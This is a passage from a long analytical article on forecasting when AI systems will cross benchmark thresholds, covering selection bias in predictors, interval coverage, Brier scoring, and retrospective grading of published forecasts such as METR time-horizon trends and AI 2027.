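All four results are consistent with the intended 90% coverage, but none is enough to demonstrate it, which would take 29 hits without a miss. The evidence on false alarms is also limited. Each of the first two blind tests included only three models that couldn't learn induction, and no false alarms in three runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%. Pooling all 33 such models, with the stricter rule where the trap required it, lowers that upper limit to about 9%.

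These bounds describe new random seeds under the same settings. When the settings change, each configuration counts as one observation, and Howe's blind tests covered only three. So few tests can mislead, since the original rule passed two and would still have failed a third because it didn't account for the learning rate's effect on the gap.

Howe acknowledges other limits. The experiments test one ability in two-layer models trained on invented languages. Researchers already knew which component forms before induction, but they know of no such precursor for most abilities that worry developers. Public models from three families show the same order of events, but Howe can't use them to test the timing of individual runs, because all five Pythia suites he examined learn induction at the same point in training.

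A frontier developer usually has only one large run, so it can't measure coverage. The invented laboratory can do slightly better. Before its thirteenth large model finishes training, the staff can write down one measurement, one line and one interval, then count each later recipe as another trial. Even if the interval never missed, they would need 29 more large models to show that it was right at least 90% of the time.

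## What does selection do to the probability of crossing a threshold?

The hypothetical laboratory believes its chosen measurement has a correlation of 0.68 with the target scores, but the true correlation is 0.3. Its estimate is too high because it selected the measurement for doing well on 12 recipes. To turn either correlation into a probability of crossing the threshold, the staff must also assume that large models' scores follow a bell curve around the line used to predict them.

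Let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of the target scores, and let x be the small model's reading, in standard deviations above or below average. With a correlation of r, the line predicts a score of

m = μ + r × σ × x

Actual scores spread around the prediction with a standard deviation of

s = σ × √(1 − r²)

The chance of reaching a threshold T is the area under that curve from T upwards:

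P(score ≥ T) = 1 − Φ((T − m)/s)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point. The correlation enters this calculation twice. If it is too high, the predicted score lies too far from the average and the spread around it is too small.

The thirteenth recipe's small model scores 2 standard deviations above average. With r = 0.68, the predicted score is 63.6 with a spread of 7.3 points. The threshold of 65 is then 0.19 standard deviations above the prediction, and the chance of reaching it is 42%. With the true correlation of 0.3, the predicted score is 56, the spread is 9.5 points, and the chance is 17%. Without a predictor, the laboratory would estimate 7%, the share of recipes that score 65 or more.

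The table repeats the calculation for other readings.

| Small model's reading | Chance of reaching 65 if r = 0.68 | Chance if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations above average | 77% | 26% |
| 2 above | 42% | 17% |
| 1 above | 13% | 10% |
| Average | 2% | 6% |
| 1 below | 0.15% | 3% |
| 2 below | 0.005% | 1.4% |

### False alarms and false reassurance

For the thirteenth recipe, nearly all the error in the crossing probability comes from the predicted score. Moving the prediction from 56 to 63.6 while keeping the correct spread would raise the probability from 17% to 44%. Narrowing the spread then lowers it slightly, to 42%, because the prediction is still just below the threshold and a narrower curve has less area above it.

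For a recipe that measures 2 standard deviations below average, both errors make the laboratory underestimate the chance of crossing the threshold. The true chance is 1.4% (one in 72). The wrong prediction alone lowers the estimate to 0.14%, and the narrow spread lowers it further to 0.005% (about one in 21,000).

For an average recipe, both correlations predict a score of 50, but the inflated one gives a 2% chance of reaching 65 instead of 6%. The difference comes entirely from the narrower spread that the inflated correlation implies.

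The two sets of probabilities agree at a reading of about 0.8 standard deviations above average. Nearly four in five recipes have lower readings than that, so with a threshold this high the inflated correlation usually understates the chance of crossing. The understatement never exceeds about 4 percentage points, which may be why it seems less alarming than an estimate of 42% in place of 17%. It still matters if people act on small probabilities. A developer that skips safety preparations whenever the estimated chance is below 0.1% would skip them for the recipe with a true chance of 1.4%, because the inflated correlation puts its chance below that cutoff.

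The forecasts are too high for some recipes and too low for others, but comparing the average forecast with the overall crossing rate won't show this. If the readings follow a bell curve, the stated probabilities average 7% over all recipes, whichever correlation the laboratory uses. Only checking each group of recipes separately could reveal the errors.

### Uncertainty about the fitted line

So far the calculation has treated the line as known, but the laboratory estimated it from 12 recipes. The standard formula for the spread of a new score around a fitted line is

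s_new = s × √(1 + 1/n + x²/(n − 1))

The 1 stands for the scatter of individual recipes, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. With so few recipes, s also needs a small correction, from 7.3 to 7.7. For a reading of 2, the three terms add up to 1.45 and the spread becomes 9.3 points. Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails, replaces the bell curve.

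Widening the error bars helps a great deal for the low-reading recipe but hardly at all for the thirteenth. The low-reading recipe's chance of crossing the threshold rises from 0.005% to about 0.6%, still less than half the true figure, while the thirteenth's rises from 42% to 44%. Wider error bars allow for larger forecast errors, but they don't change the prediction of 63.6 that the search produced.

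Changing the prediction requires a correction for selection. One of the earlier shrinkage priors, with a standard deviation of 0.3, reduced the correlation to 0.35, with a wide interval. Averaging the crossing probability over that interval gives 21% for the thirteenth recipe and 1.8% for the recipe with the low reading, both reasonably close to the true values. The result depends on the prior, though. For the thirteenth recipe, a standard deviation of 0.1 would give 9% and one of 0.5 would give 30%.

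Forecasters can also leave out the scatter and count only the uncertainty about the line, as when they refit a curve to resampled data and report the spread of the refitted predictions. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against this because that spread doesn't include how far a new observation will land from the curve. In the laboratory's case, the reported spread would be about 5 points instead of 9.

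The paper uses conformal prediction instead, which builds the interval from the errors of earlier predictions. The method assumes that the new case is interchangeable with the earlier ones, so for an extrapolation the earlier errors must come from predictions that extrapolated in the same direction. The search must also be redone for each earlier prediction, or the errors will be too small. With only 12 earlier cases, the chance that a new error exceeds the largest earlier one is 1 in 13, or about 8%, and any smaller probability comes from an assumed curve rather than the record.

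*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the effect of uncertainty about a scaling law's exponent on the forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. The x² term represents this effect for the laboratory. It contributes 0.36 to the total at a reading of 2 and would contribute 1.45 at a reading of 4, which is more than the scatter contributes.

Selection shrinks the apparent scatter even when the sample is much larger. *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments* (Hong, Kuffner and Martin, 2017) reports a simulation of 1,000 data sets, each with 50 rows and 10 variables, three of which had strong real effects. A standard criterion for choosing variables, the AIC, always kept the three real ones but often added useless ones. When it did, the estimated scatter was about 6% too small on average. Across all the simulations, the nominal 95% intervals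 for the average outcome contained the truth only 86% of the time. A 6% shortfall would by itself lower coverage only to about 94%, so most of the loss probably came from the useless variables' coefficients, which had fitted noise. Both the understated scatter and the fitted noise are worse in the laboratory's case.

*Conditional predictive inference post model selection* (2009) constructs intervals that remain valid after a search, and notes that similar results apply to whether a future value will exceed a set level. But the logarithm of the number of candidate models must be much smaller than the number of observations left over after fitting. For the laboratory, the logarithm is 3 and the number of leftover observations is about 10.

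### How much of the spread could more data remove?

At a reading of 2, scatter between recipes accounts for 69% of the variance in the formula for a new score, and uncertainty about the line accounts for the other 31%. Training more pairs of models would reduce only the uncertainty about the line.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made the same split for real models. They used 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Their statistical model gives each family hidden abilities in four skills, adds the effects of model size and training data, and turns the result into an expected score on each benchmark. Actual scores then vary around the expected score μ, now a fraction between 0 and 1, with a variance of

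μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

where φ is estimated separately for each benchmark. A small φ means that models with the same abilities can still score very differently.

To predict a new model's score, they draw plausible values for the model's constants, draw plausible abilities for its family, and then draw a score. Repeating this many times gives a predictive distribution. For large models kept out of the fit, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, nearly all the 95% intervals contained the actual scores. Most intervals were narrow, but they were wide for GPQA and MuSR, two reasoning benchmarks on which scores don't rise cleanly with size.

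They then fixed the constants and abilities at their average values and drew only the scores. The intervals kept most of their width, so estimation error was a minor part of the uncertainty, and adding more models of the same kind would narrow the forecasts only slightly. Letting φ vary with model size and training data narrowed some intervals and widened others.

A forecaster with 12 units shouldn't rely on that conclusion, because estimation error is a larger share of the total in a small sample. The test was also fairly easy, since smaller models from the same families stayed in the training data. Neither part of the interval includes uncertainty about the number of skills, which also matters here. Cai and colleagues chose four skills using the same data, partly because four were easier to interpret, although six scored slightly better on their selection criterion.

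### When will a score cross?

Some forecasts fix the score and predict the date. If scores rise in a straight line, the wait is

(threshold − current score) / yearly gain

If a model scores 40 on a benchmark and the threshold is 80, it will cross in two years at 20 points a year and in four years at 10. A forecaster who picks the steepest of several plausible trends, or the measurement that shows the fastest progress, will underestimate the wait by the same factor that they overestimate the slope.

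The time to cross the threshold is the remaining gap divided by the yearly gain, so symmetric uncertainty about the gain produces a lopsided range of dates. If the gap is 40 points and the yearly gain is 15 points with a standard error of 5, the central estimate is 2.7 years. A gain one standard error higher brings the crossing forward by eight months, and one standard error lower delays it by sixteen. The probability of crossing within t years is the probability that the yearly gain is at least 40/t, which is 16% for two years and 84% for four. Scores that flatten as they approach 100% would delay the crossing further.

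The best-known dated forecasts use METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of task they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extended a straight line on a logarithmic scale to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029. Across 10,000 randomly altered versions of the data, the 80% interval was only about two years wide, because few versions gave growth much slower than one doubling every eight months.

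An interval like that covers only the changes the analysts tried. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumed that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth of computing power. In an illustrative scenario where compute grows more slowly, the same crossing moved from 2029 to 2033. That four-year shift is twice the width of the earlier interval, and resampling past models would not have included it because it comes from a different assumption about the future. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) resamples models 10,000 times to get crossing dates for horizons of a workday, week, month and year, but calls them extrapolations and warns that its bands omit uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. It also follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, so the most capable models don't affect the slope.

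The starting point is uncertain as well. In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is too wide to show whether the model had crossed the eight-hour workday. Reaching 167 hours from the central estimate requires 5.1 doublings. These would take 22 months at the 4.3-month doubling time estimated in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, or 33 months at the longer-run doubling time of 196 days that METR (2026) reported for its updated tasks. At 4.3 months per doubling, the uncertainty about this one model's horizon alone gives a range of 13 to 28 months. A trend fitted to many models would have a more certain starting level, but *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data can't separate growth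 curves that lead to different dates.

Choices in the analysis can also shift the data points. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. Because the error was larger for recent models, it affected the slope of the trend as well as its level.

A straight line also assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute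 that horizons have grown exponentially, but a trend that includes the rapid growth from 3 to 30 minutes could make later crossings look closer than they are.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated forecast needs a defined target, a quantity to plot progress against, a rule for what counts as crossing, and an allowance for changes in the test. Using seven systems with results on both the old and revised versions of METR's tasks, Costa found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. METR's long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days after the revision, but the calculation still used the old estimates for the earliest models. A forecaster who joins scores from two versions without checking how they correspond could mistake an effect of the revision for progress.

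### One system or any system

A forecast for the thirteenth recipe doesn't answer whether any system will reach 65 by the end of next year. If several systems have chances p₁, p₂ and so on, and their errors are independent, then

P(at least one crosses) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If ten systems each have a 10% chance of crossing the threshold and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is 65%. That chance falls to about 40% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if all ten succeed or fail together.

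The same issue arises when one series has many chances to cross over time. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), which covers time series such as machine vibration and air pollution, notes that high values tend to follow high values, so crossings cluster and multiplying separate probabilities gives misleading results. The better method is to simulate whole future paths and count how many have crossed by each date.

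Forecasts that take their correlation from the same early measurement share any error in it, so adding systems doesn't average the error away. Suppose the laboratory trains 20 more recipes whose small models are all average. With r = 0.68, each has a 2% chance of reaching 65, and there is a 34% chance that at least one does. With the true correlation, these chances are 6% and 70%, so the forecast is too low by about 4 percentage points for each recipe and 36 for the group.

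A related mistake is to confuse the best score achieved at some scale with the score to expect from one new model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates "attainable" scores. It fits an S-curve to the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall below, using thousands of models that developers had trained further after pretraining. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve reaches 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

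By construction, only about 2% of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score above 54%, so 54% is not a prediction for a typical model, though a forecaster might read it as one. If 50 developers each trained such a model and the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one scored above 54%. The true chance would be lower because many of these models start from the same base model, which makes their results correlated. The 54% figure is therefore relevant to forecasting whether any developer will reach a level, but of little use for forecasting whether a particular developer will.

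The curves were fitted to models from one period and checked on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point error can be large in relative terms, because if 4% of models exceed the curve instead of 2%, crossings are twice as common as forecast. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The checks covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, so they tested whether the curves held over time but not whether they extrapolated to larger models.

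Attainable scores can rise substantially without more scale. For models with 13 billion parameters, a version of the analysis that includes release dates estimates that the attainable score on the mathematics benchmark rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast of whether any system will cross a threshold by a given date therefore has to allow for improvements in training methods, even if nobody builds a larger model.

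### When the crossing itself is uncertain

Even after a system has taken the test, people may not be able to tell whether it has crossed the threshold. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 AI models on the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. The leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with a 95% interval from 87.1% to 96.0%.

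Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote a rule before testing any models. Models would fail if the leader's whole interval lay below the threshold, pass if it lay above, and need a test with more questions if it straddled the threshold. The threshold was originally 90%, but Epstein raised it to 95% in September, after seeing the results for 25 models, arguing that a one-in-ten error rate is too high for rules that decide a subsidy or a vaccine.

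The interval contains both thresholds, so the verdict is undecided either way, and Epstein discloses the change and its timing. If every level of accuracy had seemed equally likely beforehand, though, the result would imply an 82% chance that the model's true accuracy is at least 90%, but only a 9% chance that it is at least 95%. Moving a threshold can matter as much as inflating a correlation. In the invented example, with the true correlation of 0.3, lowering the threshold from 65 to 60 would raise the thirteenth recipe's chance of crossing it from 17% to 34%.

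Whether a forecast comes true also depends on how the rule defines a crossing. A forecast that the leading score would reach 90% came true, but a forecast that its whole interval would lie above 90% did not. The laboratory counts a crossing when the measured score reaches 65. The scatter of past scores already includes the measurement noise in that score, provided the earlier large models took a test of the same length. A forecast of the model's underlying accuracy would need a slightly narrower spread.

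Finding a few errors in the answer key could also settle Epstein's question. If two of the answers marked correct for the leader turned out to be wrong, its interval would fall entirely below 95%. This is a realistic worry because Epstein had already corrected one outdated answer, and no independent clinician has yet reviewed the rest. To pass at 95%, a model would need at least 136 correct answers out of 137. If the leader kept scoring 92.7%, the test would need about 350 questions to show that the leader falls short of 95%.

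Selection affects this last step too. Epstein notes that the leader has the highest of 28 noisy scores and that the rule doesn't correct for this. The rule also sets no maximum number of questions, so someone who kept adding questions and checking the interval each time would eventually have more than a 5% chance of reaching a wrong verdict.

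## How have published threshold forecasts turned out?

Because its correlation was inflated, the invented laboratory gave the thirteenth recipe a 42% chance of reaching 65, when the true chance was 17%. Training the large model wouldn't expose the mistake, because either result is possible under both probabilities. Published forecasts are hard to check for the same reason. Each one resolves only once, so it takes a long series of forecasts to show whether the stated probabilities were right.

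### Scoring a probability

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, affects a forecaster's Brier score. The score gives each forecast a penalty of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average penalty, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records on such questions, and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5.

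If the thirteenth recipe falls short of 65, the laboratory's forecast of 42% receives a penalty of 0.18, while the correct forecast of 17% would have received 0.03. If the recipe reaches 65, the penalties are 0.34 and 0.69, so the worse forecast gets the better score 17% of the time. The laboratory's forecast has a higher average penalty, 0.20 compared with 0.14, but the difference shows only over many events.

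Suppose the staff give each of 20 independent recipes a 42% chance of crossing the threshold, when the true chance is 17%. They would expect about eight crossings but typically see three or four. Four or fewer would be significant evidence against the 42% forecast, and they would get a result that low about three times in four. But if the outcomes had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the 20 recipes would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

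### Few crossings, with shared causes

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Some questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

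The Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50% every time. But if the probabilities were right and the events independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time. If the same advances in AI drove all three, that figure could be as high as 30%. Three forecasts are too few to tell whether the forecasters were badly calibrated or a little unlucky. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework.

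Scores on different benchmarks can also depend on the same model release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. These scores settled the survey's questions on both benchmarks. The model also scored 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, which matches the figure Epoch AI first gave for a third question and later raised to 72.6%. Delaying the release of this one model by two months could have changed the answers to several questions.

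### Six methods and a forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts detailed enough to check. The table gives the typical backtest error, in percentage points, for each of their six methods. PC-1 is a single number that summarises a model's results on several benchmarks.

| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
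| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For their backtest, Pimpale and colleagues divided the 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten. That left few cases, and some test windows covered only two months. Their actual forecasts looked 11 months ahead and concerned agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, whereas most of the backtest's benchmarks are question-answering tests. The backtest was therefore easier than the forecast, and they acknowledge that it offers little evidence about longer periods.

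The team made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model. For low elicitation, they ran models with a simple program that let them type commands and edit files. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple program and 62.2% with the best public one.

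| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Closest actual result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Cybench, low | 55% | No close match | – |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The 76.8% comes from *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), which describes a run of the benchmark with the same minimal agent and instructions for every model. The leader was Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, so the result is a fair but inexact stand-in for January. The minimal agent had fewer tools than Pimpale's program, and the model ran on a setting that gives it more time to reason. That setting probably doesn't explain the 23 points, since in Anthropic's own tests the model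 scored 80.6% with extended thinking and 80.9% without it. Instead, elicitation came to matter much less. The forecasts implied a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate tooling, but the actual gap was about four.

The 82% on Cybench is the average first-attempt success rate on 39 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic gave the model a computer with standard hacking tools, so the high-elicitation forecast is the better comparison. The 55% forecast was almost certainly too low as well, but no result with a simple program is available for measuring the error.

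RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code's result and 1 is a human expert's. The 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the seven. Even if the model had scored zero on the other two, its average would be 0.81, still above the forecast.

### When the scores crossed

The same paper's dated forecasts did better than its scores would suggest. With high elicitation, its central estimate for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, about a month late, and a forum discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives the model's score as 93.9%. The paper had forecast a steady climb from 87% in January. Scores instead stayed near 81% from November to February and then jumped 13 points, so a later release would have made the same method look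 much worse.

The low-elicitation forecast was that scores would reach 90% in January 2028. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a minimal agent, so scores crossed 90% at least 16 months early.

The high-elicitation estimate for reaching 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. AI World reports that Mythos Preview solved every task on the first attempt, which puts the crossing in April 2026, the first month of the interval, or earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached nearly 100%, but according to AI World that score counted up to 30 attempts at each task.

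Scores on RE-Bench probably reached 1 about a year before the forecast's central date of December 2026. The forecast interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it would have been difficult to miss. If we count all three high-profile crossings as hits and assume they are independent, the bound used earlier for Howe's experiments shows only that intervals made this way contain the true date at least 37% of the time.

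### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story rather than as probabilities. It describes month by month how AI might progress towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. In July they added that newer data pointed to about 75%, at which a scenario year takes 16 months.

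The grade depends on how one averages the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Individual results varied widely. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's prediction.

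For METR's time horizon, the grade also depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same project, gives a range of 70% to 90%. It leaves out some older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and with them the SWE-bench miss. Removing expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but part of the rise from 65% may come from the change in the list. The update also re-estimates how much AI speeds up software research, which the graders largely have to judge for themselves.

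These grades don't directly measure calibration, because a scenario doesn't attach a probability to each event. They can show that the scenario's timeline was too fast, but not whether the project was overconfident.

### Forecasts that were too slow

On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.5's time horizon was about five hours. By February, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR had just estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, and Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

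The measurement alone hardly justified such a large change, because its 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, contained all three of Cotra's original percentiles. Cotra relied partly on the raw results, in which Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and partly on examples of agents completing software projects that would take people weeks. The timing of such reviews also introduces some selection, since forecasters are more likely to write one after a surprising result than after an ordinary one.

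Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026.

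The largest misses were about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, a Brier penalty of 0.86 if the solution holds. A well-calibrated forecaster could make one such miss, but chance is a less plausible explanation when most other forecasts erred in the same direction.

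Todd also checked five forecasts against their stated ranges, and three outcomes fell inside. If these were meant as 80% ranges, three or fewer of five outcomes would fall inside about a quarter of the time even if the ranges were well calibrated. Both missed forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, which may point to a bias, but both came from the same period of rapid progress.

In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks. They were 1.1 for RE-Bench, where the result was 1.13, and 40% for FrontierMath, where it was 40.7%. This seems to contradict Todd, but the respondents were unusually bullish about AI and looked only a year ahead, while "almost everyone" in Todd's comparison describes a wider and more sceptical group.

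### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar interactive environments, shows that early scores may be of little use to forecasters. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

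In March every model scored near zero on the new test, so there was no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster could have looked instead at its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic reports scores on that test of 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 37.6% for Opus 4.5, so a rapid rise had a precedent. But expecting the new test to follow the same pattern would have been a judgement that no data could yet check.

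GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecast that the model would reach 90% was therefore right on this set-up and wrong on the other. Unless the forecaster had named the set-up in advance, people who agreed with the forecast and people who doubted it could both say they were right.

### How much of the error comes from selection?

Selection among the six methods can explain only a little of Pimpale and colleagues' error. If the methods were equally good and differed in the backtest only by luck, the chosen method's true error would be around 11 or 12 points, instead of the 9.5 it showed. That difference of about two points is small compared with the misses of 16 and 23 points. The team also had to choose a curve shape and a definition of the frontier, which made the full candidate pool larger, but those choices would have to matter far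 more than the choice of method to explain the rest of the error.

The direction of the errors also suggests a cause other than an inflated correlation. An inflated correlation exaggerates how far an unusually strong system will rise above the average, so it should make forecasts for frontier models too high, but most of these forecasts were too low. People who used no common formula also erred in the same directions, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. The survey's medians were 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench, and the small groups in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gave 89.3% and 70.3%.

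New training methods better explain most of the forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress. Nearly all the models behind Pimpale's fits predated reasoning models, and Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same work, warned that the estimates might be too conservative for that reason. Because the warning came before the results, it deserves more weight than an explanation devised afterwards. Epoch AI later found that progress had accelerated, which fits the warning well. Todd similarly reports setting early forecasts halfway between the old trend and a faster one, when the faster one continued.

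Changes in how models are tested can produce errors just as large. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that an upgrade to its agent software and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 37.4% on this harder version of the benchmark with one agent program and 52.1% with another. A forecaster who combines results from different test setups could attribute a gain from new software to a better model.

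Scores can also rise because models have seen the answers. OpenAI says in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, so a model that scores 97% probably passed some tasks it couldn't reliably solve from the description alone. If so, contamination partly explains why a minimal agent crossed the threshold early, and the forecast was less wrong about models' ability than about their scores.

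Human judgement accounts for some of the rest. Many survey respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Others expected the tasks to stay hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. A better correlation would not have changed either belief.

Selection probably did more harm to the intervals. Pimpale and colleagues ran all 10,000 resampled data sets through the same chain of formulas, so their ranges don't account for the chance that another chain was better. In *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026), an engineer who builds trading systems, tries to measure this kind of omission. The method adapts a correction that financial analysts use when someone has tested many strategies and reported the best. The more variations a forecaster could have tried, the wider the corrected interval.

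Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted that it would widen the interval around Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of AI progress by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285, so a four-year interval would grow to about five years instead of more than nine. Saks reports this failure prominently and attributes it to the prediction rather than the method.

The result deserves little weight in either direction. The book is self-published. Saks acknowledges that the financial formula assumes independent observations from a stable process, which AI progress is not, and that forecasters rarely disclose how many variations they tried. Without that number, the factor of 1.285 mostly reflects the assumptions used to calculate it. A wider interval also doesn't correct a forecast whose centre is wrong. Applying the factor to Pimpale's Cybench forecast would move the early end of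 the interval from April to about February 2026, but the central date would still be at least eight months late.

### The case for simple trends

Given this record, a forecaster could reasonably prefer a straight line on a logarithmic scale to a more elaborate model. The line has only two constants, so it is less likely to fit the data by chance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls steady exponential growth a reasonable default for many measures of AI. Some of the survey's respondents missed the rise in Cybench because they ignored its trend, a mistake that simple extrapolation would have avoided.

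Forecasters still have to choose which period of past data to extrapolate. From a starting horizon of five hours in late 2025, METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days implies a horizon of about 20 hours at the end of 2026, while a doubling time of 4.3 months, estimated from more recent models, implies about 40. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours fell between the two and already looked too low by February 2026. Choosing the faster trend after seeing which one has fit better reintroduces selection bias, even when there are only two trends to choose from.

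Agreement between several trends can be less reassuring than it looks. The AI Futures Project now extrapolates from coding speed, revenue and time horizons. Kokotajlo takes some confidence from the three methods giving nearly the same date for automated coding, but the same person guessed the inputs to all three. According to the update, the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified model.

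### Does crossing a benchmark threshold mean the ability is there?

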